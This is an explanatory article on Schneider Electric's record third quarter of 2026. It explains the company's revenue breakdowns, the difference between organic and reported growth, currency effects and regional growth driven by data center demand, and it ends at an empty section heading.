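# Schneider Electric's record third quarter of 2026 and the data center boom

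## What is Schneider Electric, and how does it report its sales?

On October 16, 2026, Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment and industrial controls, reported third-quarter revenue of €11.46 billion. Excluding currency effects and acquisitions, revenue grew 16.9% from a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Schneider Electric Q3 2026 earnings summary*, and the company raised its 2026 targets for the second time. Chief executive Olivier Blum called data centers a key engine of growth, according to La Télé's *Schneider Electric relève ses objectifs 2026 après un trimestre record* (2026).

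### From circuit breakers to data centers

The company has its head office in Rueil-Malmaison, just west of Paris, and employs about 160,000 people. Its revenue passed €40 billion for the first time in 2025. Schneider Electric's *Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports revenue of €40,152 million and adjusted EBITA, the company's main measure of operating profit, of €7,520 million.

Schneider's older business is controlling electric current inside buildings and factories. A circuit breaker cuts off a circuit when the current gets too high. Switchgear is the assembly of breakers, switches and protective devices through which a large site receives and distributes power. Schneider acquired much of its expertise in this field by buying other companies. Merlin Gerin, a circuit-breaker maker founded in Grenoble in 1920, joined the group in 1992, according to Lazada's *About Schneider Electric*, an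 online retailer's brand profile and not a very strong source. Schneider also bought Square D, Télémécanique and Modicon. Modicon, which belongs to the company's automation side, had pioneered the programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer that runs a machine or production line.

A data center needs breakers and switchgear like any other large building, but it also needs continuous power, because even a short interruption can bring down the computers. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses batteries and electronics to carry the load when the grid fails. Schneider already owned one UPS maker, MGE UPS Systems, when it agreed in 2006 to buy American Power Conversion (APC) of Rhode Island for about $6.1 billion in cash. APC had sales of $2 billion in 2005, according to Providence Business News. ACHR News' *Schneider Electric Acquires American Power Conversion* (2006) attributed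 the growth of the UPS market to worries about grid reliability and a growing need for continuous supply. Schneider Electric (2007) announced on February 14, 2007 that it had completed the purchase, and it merged APC with MGE into a single critical power and cooling unit with about $3 billion in sales.

Besides batteries, APC sold cooling and management equipment and a packaged design for whole data centers called InfraStruXure, so Schneider also acquired a way of selling to data center builders. The business has since grown into one of the company's largest. Parodi (2026) reported for Reuters that Schneider now supplies cooling units, server racks and power distribution equipment, and that data centers and networks account for about 30% of its orders. Schneider spent another €814 million in early 2025 on Motivair, an American maker of liquid cooling systems. On October 5, 2026, it announced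 a plan to buy the American software company PTC for $22.6 billion, which would be its largest purchase. The third quarter had already ended, so the quarter's figures do not include PTC.

### Four ways to divide the same revenue

Schneider breaks down its revenue by business, by what it sells, by type of customer, and by region. Each breakdown covers the same revenue, so a cooling system sold for a data center in Ohio counts once in each.

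Schneider Electric has two businesses. Energy Management, which had revenue of €33,130 million in 2025, sells equipment that distributes, backs up and controls electricity, as well as cooling for data centers. Industrial Automation, which had revenue of €7,022 million, sells controls, drives and software to factories and process plants. Its customers include "discrete" manufacturers, which make countable things such as machines and packages, and "process" industries such as chemicals, where material flows continuously. "Hybrid" industries combine the two, and Schneider includes semiconductor plants among them. Because Energy Management is almost five times the size of Industrial Automation, it largely determines the group's growth rate. It is also more profitable, with adjusted EBITA of 21.8% of revenue in 2025, compared with 14.2% for Industrial Automation.

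Schneider also divides its sales by what it calls "business models". Products, 47% of revenue in 2025, are standard catalogue items such as breakers. Systems, at 34%, are equipment that Schneider engineers and assembles for a particular project. Most of the large data center orders are in this category, including prefabricated power rooms, cooling equipment and big UPS units. Software and Services make up the other 19%. More than half of that is field service, in which technicians install, commission and maintain equipment. The rest is digital services and software, including AVEVA, which makes software for running industrial plants. Systems have a lower gross margin than the rest, so the split affects profit as well as sales.

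The third way Schneider divides its sales is by end-market. The four end-markets are Data Center and Networks, Buildings, Industry, and Infrastructure. Buildings covers homes as well as hospitals, shops and offices, and Infrastructure covers power grids, transport and water. Data Center and Networks includes both what the company calls "pure" data centers and Distributed IT, the smaller installations of computers and network equipment outside them. The two can grow at very different speeds.

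Customers in the same end-market may buy from both businesses. Semiconductor factories do, and some data center operators buy automation equipment. Schneider's quarterly tables break down sales in euros only by business and region. The company describes end-market growth in phrases such as "low-single digit" or "strong double-digit", so an outsider has to estimate how many euros of growth came from data centers. No single customer accounts for more than 10% of revenue, according to Schneider Electric's half-year financial report, *Rapport financier semestriel* (2026).

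Schneider changed its reporting regions on January 1, 2026. Until then it reported on North America, Western Europe, Asia Pacific and Rest of the World. It now reports on North America, Europe, China & East Asia, and South Asia & International. In a notice of February 26, Schneider Electric (2026) said it made the change to match its internal reporting structure. North America stayed the same. Central and Eastern Europe moved from Rest of the World to join Western Europe in the new Europe region. From Asia Pacific, China, Japan, Korea and Southeast Asia went into China & East Asia, while India and Australia went into South Asia & International, which also covers the Middle East, Africa and South America, including Brazil.

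Revenue for the first half of 2025 is available under both the old and new regional breakdowns. The old-region figures below are the nine-month totals minus the third-quarter figures in Schneider Electric's *Third Quarter 2025 Revenues* (2025). The new-region figures come from the half-year report of 2026.

| Region until 2025 | First half 2025 (€ million) | Region from 2026 | First half 2025, recast (€ million) |
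|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 7,341 | North America | 7,341 |
| Western Europe | 4,426 | Europe | 4,910 |
| Asia Pacific | 5,287 | China & East Asia | 3,356 |
| Rest of the World | 2,282 | South Asia & International | 3,729 |
| Total | 19,336 | Total | 19,336 |

Sales figures from the old and new regional breakdowns are not directly comparable. The new Europe had revenue of €5,305 million in the first half of 2026, which was 20% more than the old Western Europe had a year earlier, but growth within the same borders was 8%. Revenue in China & East Asia was 28% lower than in the old Asia Pacific a year earlier, although it rose 13% within the same borders. The 6.4% organic growth that Schneider reported for Asia Pacific in the third quarter of 2025 likewise has no counterpart in 2026. To allow comparisons, the company published unaudited figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025, recast to the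 new regions. Only North America has a comparable series that goes back before 2023.

### Growth, orders and profit

Reported growth is the change in revenue in euros. Schneider earns most of its revenue in other currencies, so a weaker dollar reduces the total even when American customers buy more. Organic growth excludes this currency effect and what the company calls "scope", the revenue it gains or loses by buying and selling businesses.

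Reported and organic growth differed widely in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue rose by about €440 million to €9,767 million, a reported growth of 4.7%. Schneider Electric's *First Quarter 2026 Revenues* (2026) puts the loss from currencies at €623 million and the net gain from acquisitions and disposals at €92 million, which leaves about €970 million of growth from businesses the company already owned. Relative to the previous year's revenue at 2026 exchange rates, that is close to the 11.2% organic growth the company announced. In the second quarter the currency loss shrank to €124 million, and reported growth rose to 14.5% while organic growth rose to 16.5%. Organic growth thus increased by 5.3 percentage points between the two quarters, about half the 9.8-point increase in reported growth. In the third quarter reported growth was 17.9%, higher than organic growth of 16.9%, and press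 accounts use either number.

Schneider counts an acquisition's sales as scope for the first twelve months and includes them in organic growth after that. The scope effect can be large. In 2007, the year APC joined, Schneider's revenue rose 26% but organic growth was 13.9%, and APC presumably explains most of the difference. Motivair's sales have been included in the organic figure since the second quarter of 2026, according to Schneider Electric's *Half Year 2026 Results* (2026), so any growth in its cooling systems now adds to the headline rate.

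Organic growth includes price increases, so it differs from growth in the quantity of equipment sold. In the first half of 2026, higher prices on Products alone brought in €280 million, roughly a tenth of the organic growth. For Argentina and Türkiye, where inflation is very high, Schneider Electric counts the accounting adjustment for inflation as a currency effect but keeps its own price increases in the organic figure.

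All these growth rates compare a quarter with the same quarter of the year before, because sales rise and fall within the year. Sales in the four quarters of 2025 were about €9.3 billion, €10.0 billion, €9.7 billion and €11.1 billion. Third-quarter sales were 3% lower than in the second quarter, but grew 9% organically from the third quarter of 2024. Sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 12% lower than in the previous quarter, but the company could still fairly call the quarter a strong start to the year.

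Year-on-year comparisons can also mislead, because an unusual quarter distorts the growth rate reported a year later. Schneider booked one particularly large data center order in early 2025, which made growth in data center orders look slower in early 2026. Throughout its reports, Schneider calls an unusually strong earlier period a "high base" of comparison and an unusually weak one a "low base".

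In these reports, "demand" means new orders received in the period, while "sales" means revenue, which comes later, as Schneider delivers. The two can move in opposite directions. Orders for process and hybrid automation picked up in the second half of 2025, but sales still slipped in the first quarter of 2026 because customers had ordered little a year earlier. Blum's claim of "triple-digit" growth in data center demand in the third quarter of 2026 therefore means that orders at least doubled. Data center revenue may have grown much more slowly.

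Schneider's backlog is the total value of orders it has received but not yet delivered. Backlog is measured on a given day, while demand is measured over a quarter. The backlog rises when new orders exceed deliveries and falls when deliveries exceed new orders. At the end of 2025 it was €25,362 million, or about seven and a half months of revenue at that year's pace.

Schneider defines EBITA, a measure of profit, as earnings before interest, taxes and the amortization of "purchase accounting intangibles". When one company buys another, the buyer assigns a value to intangible assets such as brands, patents and customer relationships, then deducts part of that value from its profit each year. EBITA excludes this deduction. Adjusted EBITA also excludes restructuring costs, write-downs of goodwill (the part of a purchase price that no identifiable asset explains) and some other operating items,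 such as acquisition costs.

Schneider's adjusted EBITA was €7,520 million in 2025. Subtracting €287 million for restructuring, €77 million for other items and €457 million for amortization left an operating profit of €6,699 million. After interest, tax, write-downs of investments and minority owners' share of profit, net income was €4,163 million. The adjusted EBITA margin, which is adjusted EBITA divided by revenue, was 18.7%. The company states changes in this margin in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

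Adjusted EBITA helps show how the ordinary business is doing, but it makes profit look a little better than it is. The three items Schneider subtracted to reach its operating profit came to about 11% of adjusted EBITA in 2025, and some of them recur. The company expects €500 million of extra restructuring costs from 2025 to 2027, on top of a normal €100 million to €150 million a year. In the first half of 2026, adjusted EBITA also excluded a €128 million write-down of development costs, which followed a decision to simplify the Industrial Automation range.

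Schneider publishes its profit only twice a year, in its half-year and full-year results. Its first- and third-quarter reports give sales but no costs or earnings. So when the company raised its profit target on October 16, 2026, it did not disclose what it had earned since June. Those earnings will be included in the full-year results (the 2025 results came out in late February). The full-year results split the year into halves, so Schneider is unlikely to publish a profit figure for the third quarter alone.

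## What did the company report for the third quarter of 2026, and in what sense was it a record?

The announcement of October 16, 2026 covered sales and orders but not profit. Third-quarter revenue was €11,460 million, up 17.9% as reported and 16.9% organically, according to Quartr. Energy Management had revenue of €9,615 million, up 18.8% organically, and Industrial Automation had €1,845 million, up 8.1%. Revenue for the first nine months was €32,686 million, up 12.5% as reported and 15.0% organically.

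Quartr produces its summaries with software, which can make mistakes, but these figures agree with each other and with the company's earlier reports. The revenues of the two businesses add up to the group total. The €21,226 million that Schneider Electric reported for the first half plus the third quarter's €11,460 million equals the nine-month figure. Schneider Electric (2025) reported revenue of €9,721 million for the third quarter of 2025, so the 2026 figure is 17.9% higher.

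Energy Management accounted for nearly all of the growth. A year earlier it had sales of €8.04 billion, compared with €1.69 billion for Industrial Automation, according to Investing.com's *Schneider Electric sales rise 9% on automation, data center demand; outlook kept* (2025). If each division's organic growth is weighted by those sales, Energy Management contributed about 15.5 percentage points of the 16.9% total and Industrial Automation about 1.4 points. Energy Management's organic growth was faster than the 17.7% it recorded in the second quarter. Industrial Automation's slowed from 11.0% to 8.1%, still slightly above its 7.7% for the first half.

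### From reported to organic growth

Anyone can roughly reproduce the organic growth rate from four published numbers by adjusting revenue from a year earlier to cover the same businesses, at the same exchange rates, as the new figure.

| Step | € million |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | 9,721 |
| Net effect of acquisitions and disposals | −36 |
| Effect of currencies | +114 |
| Adjusted revenue for the third quarter of 2025 | 9,799 |
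| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 11,460 |
| Organic increase | 1,661 |

The €36 million is negative because Schneider has sold some small businesses whose revenue was still in the 2025 figure. Leaving that revenue in would make the company look as if it had lost customers. The €114 million is positive because the dollars, yuan and other currencies that Schneider earned in the third quarter of 2025 would have been worth more euros at 2026 exchange rates.

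Dividing €11,460 million by €9,799 million gives growth of 16.95%, which is consistent with the official 16.9% because the inputs are rounded to the nearest million. The same method gives 15.0% for the nine months, which matches the official figure, and 16.7% for the second quarter, where the company reported 16.5%. The method is therefore accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

A quicker method is to take the reported growth of 17.9%, subtract the 1.2% that came from currencies and add back the 0.4% lost to disposals. This gives 17.1%, which is slightly too high because it is still a percentage of the original €9,721 million, while organic growth uses an adjusted base that is €78 million larger.

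Acquisitions and disposals have had little effect on revenue in 2026. They added €92 million in the first quarter, when Motivair's sales still counted as an acquisition, but reduced revenue by €61 million in the second quarter and €36 million in the third. Over the nine months, they reduced it by about €5 million. In July, Schneider Electric predicted a full-year effect of around zero, based on the deals it had completed by then. These figures also include some minor reclassifications of products between businesses.

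### Why currencies helped in the third quarter and hurt in the second

A currency effect reflects how exchange rates have changed since the same quarter a year earlier, so it can change sign either because rates moved recently or because they moved a year ago.

Currency effects added €114 million in the third quarter, mainly because of the Chinese yuan and the US dollar, according to Quartr. In the second quarter they had subtracted €124 million, which Schneider Electric attributed mostly to a weaker dollar and Indian rupee, partly offset by a stronger yuan.

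Currency conversions in news reports on Schneider's results show that the dollar rose against the euro. At the end of October 2025, Investing.com converted the company's €9.72 billion into $11.28 billion, or about $1.16 to the euro. On October 16, 2026, *Schneider Electric raises 2026 targets again on booming data centre demand* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, used a rate of about $1.12. A switchboard sold for $100,000 would have added roughly €86,200 to revenue at the first rate and €89,000 at the second, an increase of more than 3%. Both rates come from single days after the quarters had ended, so they illustrate the change but do not measure the quarterly averages. The effect on the group is large because North America provides about 40% of its revenue.

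The base of comparison also mattered, because the dollar fell steeply against the euro in the first half of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Schneider was comparing its American sales with a period when the dollar was worth much more in euros, and currency effects cost it €623 million. By the third quarter, it was comparing them with a period when the dollar had already fallen.

Most of the acceleration in Schneider Electric's reported growth came from currency effects. Reported growth rose by 3.4 percentage points, from 14.5% in the second quarter to 17.9% in the third, while organic growth rose by only 0.4 points, from 16.5% to 16.9%. Currency effects reduced revenue by 1.2% in the second quarter and increased it by 1.2% in the third. Over the first nine months, they still reduced revenue by about €633 million, which is why reported growth for that period is 2.5 points lower than organic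 growth.

Schneider had told investors to expect the reversal. In July it estimated that currencies would reduce full-year 2026 revenue by €400 million to €500 million. They had already reduced it by €747 million in the first half, so the estimate implied a gain of roughly €250 million to €350 million in the second half. The third quarter accounted for €114 million of that gain.

### How the result compared with forecasts

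Before reporting its results, Schneider collects forecasts from the analysts who follow it and publishes the average, known as the consensus. The consensus for third-quarter revenue was €11.13 billion. Actual revenue was about €330 million, or 3%, higher, according to ABC Bourse's *Schneider Electric bat tous ses records et relève ses objectifs* (2026).

The €114 million currency gain would account for only about a third of the €330 million even if the analysts had ignored exchange rates completely. They had probably already included much of the gain, since the company had published its currency estimate in July.

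The consensus forecast amounted to reported growth of 14.5%, the same as in the second quarter. With the actual currency and disposal effects, that would have meant organic growth of about 13.6%, so analysts expected the underlying business to slow by almost three percentage points. They had some reason to, because Schneider's July target for the full year implied organic growth of about 12% at most in the second half. The result beat the analysts' forecast, which was already more optimistic than the company's target, and Schneider then raised the target.

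In the third quarter of 2025, revenue of €9.72 billion was slightly below the consensus of €9.78 billion, according to Investing.com. Organic growth was better than analysts had forecast, according to the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *Schneider Electric beats organic growth forecast* (2025). Exchange rates can cause such a split because they affect the forecast in euros but not the organic rate. The 2026 result is not ambiguous in this way, because revenue in euros was well above the consensus, by a margin much larger than the currency gain.

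### Was it a record?

The table shows revenue for the last five quarters. The third column compares each quarter with the previous one, in euros and without adjustment.

| Quarter | Revenue (€ million) | Change from previous quarter | Organic growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 9,721 | −3% | 9.0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 11,095 | +14% | 10.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 9,767 | −12% | 11.2% |
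| Second quarter of 2026 | 11,459 | +17% | 16.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 11,460 | 0% | 16.9% |

Revenue was the highest for any third quarter, €1,739 million above the previous record, set in 2025. But a growing company sets this kind of record almost every year. Schneider Electric (2023) called its €8.8 billion an all-time high for a third quarter, and Schneider Electric (2024) called its €9.3 billion "a record for Q3". The size of the 2026 increase is more unusual. It was nearly twice the combined third-quarter increases of 2024 (about €0.5 billion) and 2025 (about €0.4 billion).

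It was also the highest revenue for any quarter, but it exceeded the second quarter of 2026 by only €1 million. Schneider Electric had described the fourth quarter of 2025, when revenue was €11,095 million, as "a record high quarter", and revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was higher still. Rounded to the nearest €10 million, the second- and third-quarter figures are identical. Reuters' *France's Schneider Electric raises 2026 guidance on data-centre demand* (2026) gave second-quarter revenue as €11.46 billion in July, and in October the agency described the same number as a record high.

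A difference of €1 million is too small to indicate anything about the business. At the exchange rates of the third quarter of 2025, revenue would have been roughly €11.35 billion, more than €100 million below the second quarter. The all-time record therefore depended on changes in exchange rates, though revenue would still have comfortably set a third-quarter record without them.

Energy Management's revenue rose by €21 million between the second and third quarters, to a record high. Industrial Automation's revenue fell by €20 million to €1,845 million, which was also below its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, roughly €1.9 billion.

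Sales vary with the season, so none of this means that growth had stopped. Adding up four consecutive quarters removes the seasonal variation. In the twelve months to September 2026, Schneider had revenue of about €43.8 billion, 9% more than in calendar 2025.

Schneider itself seems to have claimed a record only for third quarters. The Swiss news agency ATS, in the article published by La Télé, and the Italian agency Radiocor, in *Schneider Electric*, both quoted the company's word "record" without saying what it was compared with. Quartr's summary, which draws on the company's report and presentation, has "Record Q3 revenue". This fits Schneider's usual wording. It used "a record high quarter" for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when revenue passed every earlier quarter by a wide margin, and added "for Q3" in 2024, when the record applied only to third quarters.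 Blum did claim an outright record for the backlog at the end of September, but press accounts of the announcement did not give its value.

The all-time high is unlikely to last long. The fourth quarter was the largest of 2025, at €11,095 million, and reported growth of 3.3% would be enough to pass €11,460 million.

### Was growth the fastest since 2021?

ABC Bourse said that Schneider's growth was its strongest since 2021. This claim concerns the organic growth rate of 16.9% and does not follow from the record revenue, because a company can have its highest revenue ever while growing slowly.

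The claim is plausible. Organic growth of 16.9% is the highest of the last five quarters and well above the 12% and 8.0% reported for the third quarters of 2023 and 2024. The quarters most likely to contradict the claim are those of 2022 and the first half of 2023, when high inflation allowed manufacturers to raise prices quickly, which would have lifted organic growth even if sales volumes grew little. ABC Bourse is the only source for the claim over those six quarters. Growth was also only 0.4 percentage points higher than in the second quarter of 2026, so much the same could have been said of that quarter.

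The growth rates for 2021 also compared sales with the low base of 2020, when lockdowns had closed factories and building sites. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 instead came on top of a 9.0% rise a year earlier, bringing organic growth over the two years to about 27%.

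## Which regions grew, and by how much?

Sales grew in all four of Schneider's regions in the third quarter of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Schneider Electric Q3 Revenues Climb On Data Center Growth; Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Neither dpa-AFX nor Quartr gave growth rates by region, so the table below shows second-quarter figures from Schneider Electric's half-year release. Third-quarter figures can then be estimated from the division totals and from sales a year earlier.

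| Region, second quarter of 2026 | Energy Management revenue (€ million) | Reported growth | Organic growth | Industrial Automation revenue (€ million) | Reported growth | Organic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4,174 | 21.0% | 24.8% | 402 | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Europe | 2,178 | 7.3% | 7.8% | 570 | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| China & East Asia | 1,565 | 19.7% | 19.7% | 493 | 21.1% | 19.6% |
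| South Asia & International | 1,677 | 9.1% | 13.2% | 400 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Total | 9,594 | 15.3% | 17.7% | 1,865 | 10.4% | 11.0% |

North America is by far the largest market for Energy Management, with 44% of the division's sales and more than two and a half times the revenue of China & East Asia. It is less clear which of the two grew faster, because the lead changed between the first and second quarters.

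### North America against China and East Asia

In the first quarter of 2026, Energy Management grew faster in China & East Asia than in North America. Schneider Electric reported organic growth of 17.6% in China & East Asia and 15.9% in North America. Reported growth was 9.0% and 8.0%, respectively.

North America's organic growth rate overtook China & East Asia's in the second quarter. It rose by almost nine percentage points to 24.8%, while the rate in China & East Asia rose by about two points to 19.7%. North America accounted for roughly three-quarters of the acceleration in Energy Management from the first quarter to the second.

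Several things changed in North America between the first and second quarters. Data centers led US growth in both, but in the second Schneider Electric described "very strong growth" in prefabricated systems, cooling and UPS units. Higher prices also contributed more in the second quarter, although most of the growth still came from volume. US sales to the Buildings end-market fell in the first quarter but grew in the second, as offices and other non-residential buildings outweighed weak housing. Sales in Mexico fell sharply in the first quarter because customers had still been buying normally a year earlier, before the trade uncertainty of 2025. The decline shrank to a mid-single-digit rate in the second quarter, when the comparison was with a weaker period. Motivair's liquid cooling systems, which entered the organic figure in the second quarter, may also have helped growth in the region.

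Exchange rates can change which region grew faster. In the second quarter, reported revenue from both businesses combined grew 20.1% in China & East Asia and 19.5% in North America. Organic growth, which excludes the effects of currencies and disposals, was higher in North America, at 23.1% compared with 19.7% in China & East Asia. The dollar had weakened against the euro over the year, and the yuan had strengthened.

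If each yuan is worth 3% more in euros than a year before, a 20% rise in Chinese sales in yuan becomes a 23.6% rise in euros. In the third quarter, the dollar's effect on reported sales had also turned positive, so reported growth probably overstated organic growth in both regions. A reported lead for China & East Asia would therefore be weak evidence of faster organic growth unless it were several percentage points wide.

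### How many euros each region added

In the second quarter, North American Energy Management grew 24.8% organically, adding about €830 million in revenue, and China & East Asia grew 19.7%, adding about €260 million. The amount added is this year's revenue minus last year's revenue on a comparable basis, which is calculated by dividing this year's revenue by one plus the organic growth rate. For North American Energy Management, €4,174 million divided by 1.248 gives about €3,345 million for last year. For China & East Asia, €1,565 million divided by 1.197 gives about €1,307 million.

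| Energy Management | Organic growth, first quarter | Added (€ million) | Organic growth, second quarter | Added (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 15.9% | 460 | 24.8% | 830 |
| Europe | 9.1% | 170 | 7.8% | 160 |
| China & East Asia | 17.6% | 195 | 19.7% | 260 |
| South Asia & International | 7.3% | 95 | 13.2% | 195 |

In the first quarter, China & East Asia grew faster than North America but added less than half as many euros because it started from a smaller base. One percentage point of growth was worth about €29 million in North America and about €11 million in China & East Asia. North America contributed half of the division's organic growth in the first quarter and 58% in the second.

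South Asia & International had €500 million less revenue than Europe in the second quarter, but it added more revenue because it grew much faster.

### An estimate for the third quarter

Energy Management had third-quarter revenue of €9,615 million and organic growth of 18.8%, so by the same method it added about €1,520 million across the four regions.

North America's Energy Management revenue was €3,463 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Schneider Electric, 2025). This figure can serve as the starting point for measuring growth because the region's borders did not change in 2026. Revenue in the rest of the world was almost €4.6 billion. If the other three regions divided it in the same proportions as in the first half of 2025, Europe had about €1.9 billion, South Asia & International about €1.5 billion and China & East Asia about €1.2 billion.

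If Europe and South Asia & International grew at the same organic rates as in the second quarter, they added about €340 million together, leaving about €1,180 million for North America and China & East Asia. The table shows three ways to divide that remainder between the two regions.

| If North America grew by | North America added (€ million) | China & East Asia added (€ million) | China & East Asia grew by |
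|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 770 | 410 | 33% |
| 25% | 870 | 310 | 25% |
| 28% | 980 | 200 | 16% |

North America and China & East Asia would have grown equally fast at about 25%, almost exactly North America's second-quarter rate. North America therefore probably kept its lead if its growth accelerated, but probably lost it to China & East Asia if its growth slowed even a little. The 25% estimate depends on the growth assumed for the other regions, and each additional percentage point in Europe would lower it by about 0.4 points.

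Growth in China & East Asia was measured against a weaker year-earlier quarter than growth in North America. Excluding currency effects and acquisitions, North American Energy Management sales grew 16.6% in the third quarter of 2025, after a reported 18.3% in the same quarter of 2024, which put them about 38% above their level two years before. In China, Schneider Electric reported only low-single-digit growth across its businesses in the third quarter of 2025. That weaker base would lift China's growth rate in the third quarter of 2026 even if customers' spending followed the same path as in the spring.

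Systems, the category that includes most large data center orders, grew 28% in the second quarter and 22% in the third, according to Schneider Electric and Quartr. North American growth has relied heavily on Systems, so the slowdown is consistent with slower growth in North America. The evidence is weak because Schneider sells Systems in every region.

It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that China & East Asia had faster organic growth in the third quarter. It is much safer to say that North America contributed more growth in euros. Under these assumptions, the two regions would have contributed equally only if growth had fallen to about 17% in North America and reached about 48% in China & East Asia, and nothing in the first two quarters was close to that combination.

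### Who buys in North America

The main American customers are hyperscalers and colocation operators. Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, run very large data centers for their own cloud and AI services. Colocation operators build data centers and rent out space and power in them. Schneider Electric singled out hyperscalers and large colocation customers as the buyers of its prefabricated systems, cooling and UPS units in the second quarter.

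This pattern was already visible in 2025. In October of that year, the trade publication Facilities Dive reported that hyperscalers could spend close to $200 billion on data centers in 2025. Hilary Maxson, then Schneider's chief financial officer, told analysts that orders were strong, particularly in North America and China, and that demand from newer AI companies was accelerating.

Schneider's sales in Canada grew by double digits in each of the first two quarters of 2026. In the first quarter, higher sales to data centers and infrastructure made up for lower sales to industry and buildings. In the second, Schneider reported sales to Canadian colocation operators and for what it called emerging AI-related investments.

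Outside data centers, North American sales were mixed. Semiconductor plants and energy and chemical companies bought more in the United States in the second quarter, but sales to Industry and Infrastructure as a whole fell, and the housing market stayed weak. Because several of these other markets were shrinking, sales to data centers must have grown considerably faster than the region's overall 24.8%.

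### Who buys in China and East Asia

Chinese data center customers are a different group of companies. Schneider Electric listed social media companies, banks and telecoms operators in the first quarter, and described its large customers as social media, e-commerce and technology providers in the second. Energy Management sales in China grew at a "strong double-digit" rate in the first quarter and a "double-digit" rate in the second. The company's change in wording suggests that growth slowed somewhat.

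Growth elsewhere in the region seems to have made up for it. East Asia had double-digit growth in the first quarter, when Indonesia and Thailand grew fastest, and strong double-digit growth in the second. Indonesia and Malaysia led in the second quarter as Schneider delivered equipment for data center projects there, and similar projects raised sales in Thailand and Japan. The company did not name the customers, so they may include foreign cloud companies as well as local operators.

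Semiconductor factories were the region's other large source of growth. Like data centers, they need a continuous supply of power. Demand from chipmakers drove strong growth in Japan and Taiwan in the first quarter. In China, makers of electronics and electric vehicles also bought more that quarter, and renewable power plants bought more in the second quarter.

Chinese housing remained weak, but Schneider says its exposure to the country's building market is now relatively limited, so the weakness lowers regional growth less than it once would have.

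### Europe, where data center sales fell

Europe is Energy Management's second-largest region and was its slowest-growing in the second quarter. The region grew 9.1% organically in the first quarter, led by data centers. Its data center sales declined in the second quarter, but Schneider did not say by how much.

Schneider Electric attributed the decline in European sales to a strong second quarter of 2025, when it delivered a lot of data center equipment in several European countries. This is plausible, because orders from data center operators at least doubled across the company in the second quarter of 2026, with strong demand in all four regions. The decline therefore does not appear to reflect a general loss of customers.

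Individual projects can change a country's growth rate. In Spain, Energy Management sales rose at a strong double-digit rate in the first quarter, with data centers among the main causes. In the second quarter, growth fell to mid-single digits and came from non-residential buildings and power grids. Meanwhile, data center deliveries raised sales in the Netherlands and in Central and Eastern Europe.

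BNN Bloomberg's *Schneider Electric beats organic growth forecast as AI boom fuels data centre* (2025) reported delays to data center projects in Europe and discussed the availability of grid power. An operator that cannot connect to the grid has less reason to take delivery of its equipment, so such delays could push sales into a later quarter.

Europe still added about €160 million in the second quarter. Since data center sales fell, the division's other European sales must have grown by more than the 7.8% average. Much of the increase came from utilities modernizing and digitalizing their grids. Sales grew at a double-digit rate in Italy and a high-single-digit rate in Germany, and infrastructure grew strongly in both. France, the United Kingdom and Spain had mid-single-digit growth. Housing also improved in Europe, but not in the United States or China.

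Europe's results therefore help show how much Schneider depends on data centers. The region lost its main source of growth between the first and second quarters, but its organic growth slowed by only 1.3 percentage points. It is still growing only about half as fast as the group.

### India and Australia

Energy Management's organic growth in South Asia & International, which includes India and Australia, rose from 7.3% in the first quarter to 13.2% in the second. India and Australia grew for different reasons.

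Growth in Australia went from double-digit to strong double-digit between the two quarters. Data center projects were the main cause in both, and a better housing market helped somewhat in the first.

Growth in India was much broader, with all four end-markets contributing strongly in the second quarter. Sales of backup power and batteries to households were an important part of it. Schneider Electric sells under several brands in India and reaches both cities and rural areas. In April, the company said it expected the United States and India to lead its growth in 2026. Of the two, India is the better example of growth that does not rely on data centers.

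Exchange rates offset much of this growth in the reported figures. In the first quarter, Energy Management revenue in South Asia & International fell 3.7% as reported despite organic growth of 7.3%, a gap of 11 points. The gap narrowed to about four points in the second quarter. Schneider named the Indian rupee among the currencies that had weakened against the euro in both quarters.

The rest of the region grew more slowly. The Middle East provided less than 5% of group revenue in 2025, and sales there fell slightly in the first quarter, then grew by a mid-single-digit percentage in the second, despite the conflict. In South America, deliveries to large projects raised Energy Management revenue by a mid-single-digit percentage while sales of standard products fell.

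Much of South Asia & International faced a harder comparison in the third quarter of 2026, because India, Australia and the Middle East had all grown at double-digit rates a year earlier, according to Schneider Electric. If the region's growth slowed as a result, North America and China & East Asia must have contributed more than estimated above, unless Europe made up the difference.

### Factory automation follows a different map

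Industrial Automation's sales are spread more evenly across regions than Energy Management's. Europe is Industrial Automation's largest region, and North America provided only 22% of its revenue in the second quarter.

China & East Asia grew fastest in this business and added the most sales. Its organic growth rose from 5.1% in the first quarter to 19.6% in the second, and it added about €80 million, or 44% of the division's organic increase. Europe added about €45 million, and the other two regions about €30 million each. In China, the increase came mainly from discrete manufacturing, including makers of packaging and material-handling machines and customers that serve export markets. Chipmakers and a wider recovery in discrete manufacturing raised sales in Japan.

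European growth of 8.2% depended more on software. AVEVA grew at a strong double-digit rate as customers in Sweden, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain renewed multi-year subscriptions. Sales to discrete manufacturers grew at only a mid-single-digit rate. The timing of renewals can also reduce sales, as it did in France, where Industrial Automation sales fell slightly.

Some automation sales come from the data center boom. Schneider Electric mentioned data center customers among the buyers of discrete automation equipment in the United States, where Industrial Automation grew at a mid-single-digit rate. But automation sales in all of North America grew by only about €30 million in the second quarter, compared with €830 million for Energy Management, which sells electrical and cooling equipment.

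Industrial Automation added about €140 million in the third quarter, down from about €185 million in the second. If China & East Asia again added €80 million, the other three regions together added only about €60 million, a little over half of what they added in the second quarter. Either growth in Asia slowed from its unusually high rate, or growth elsewhere slowed sharply, or both.

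## What does an AI data center buy from Schneider?

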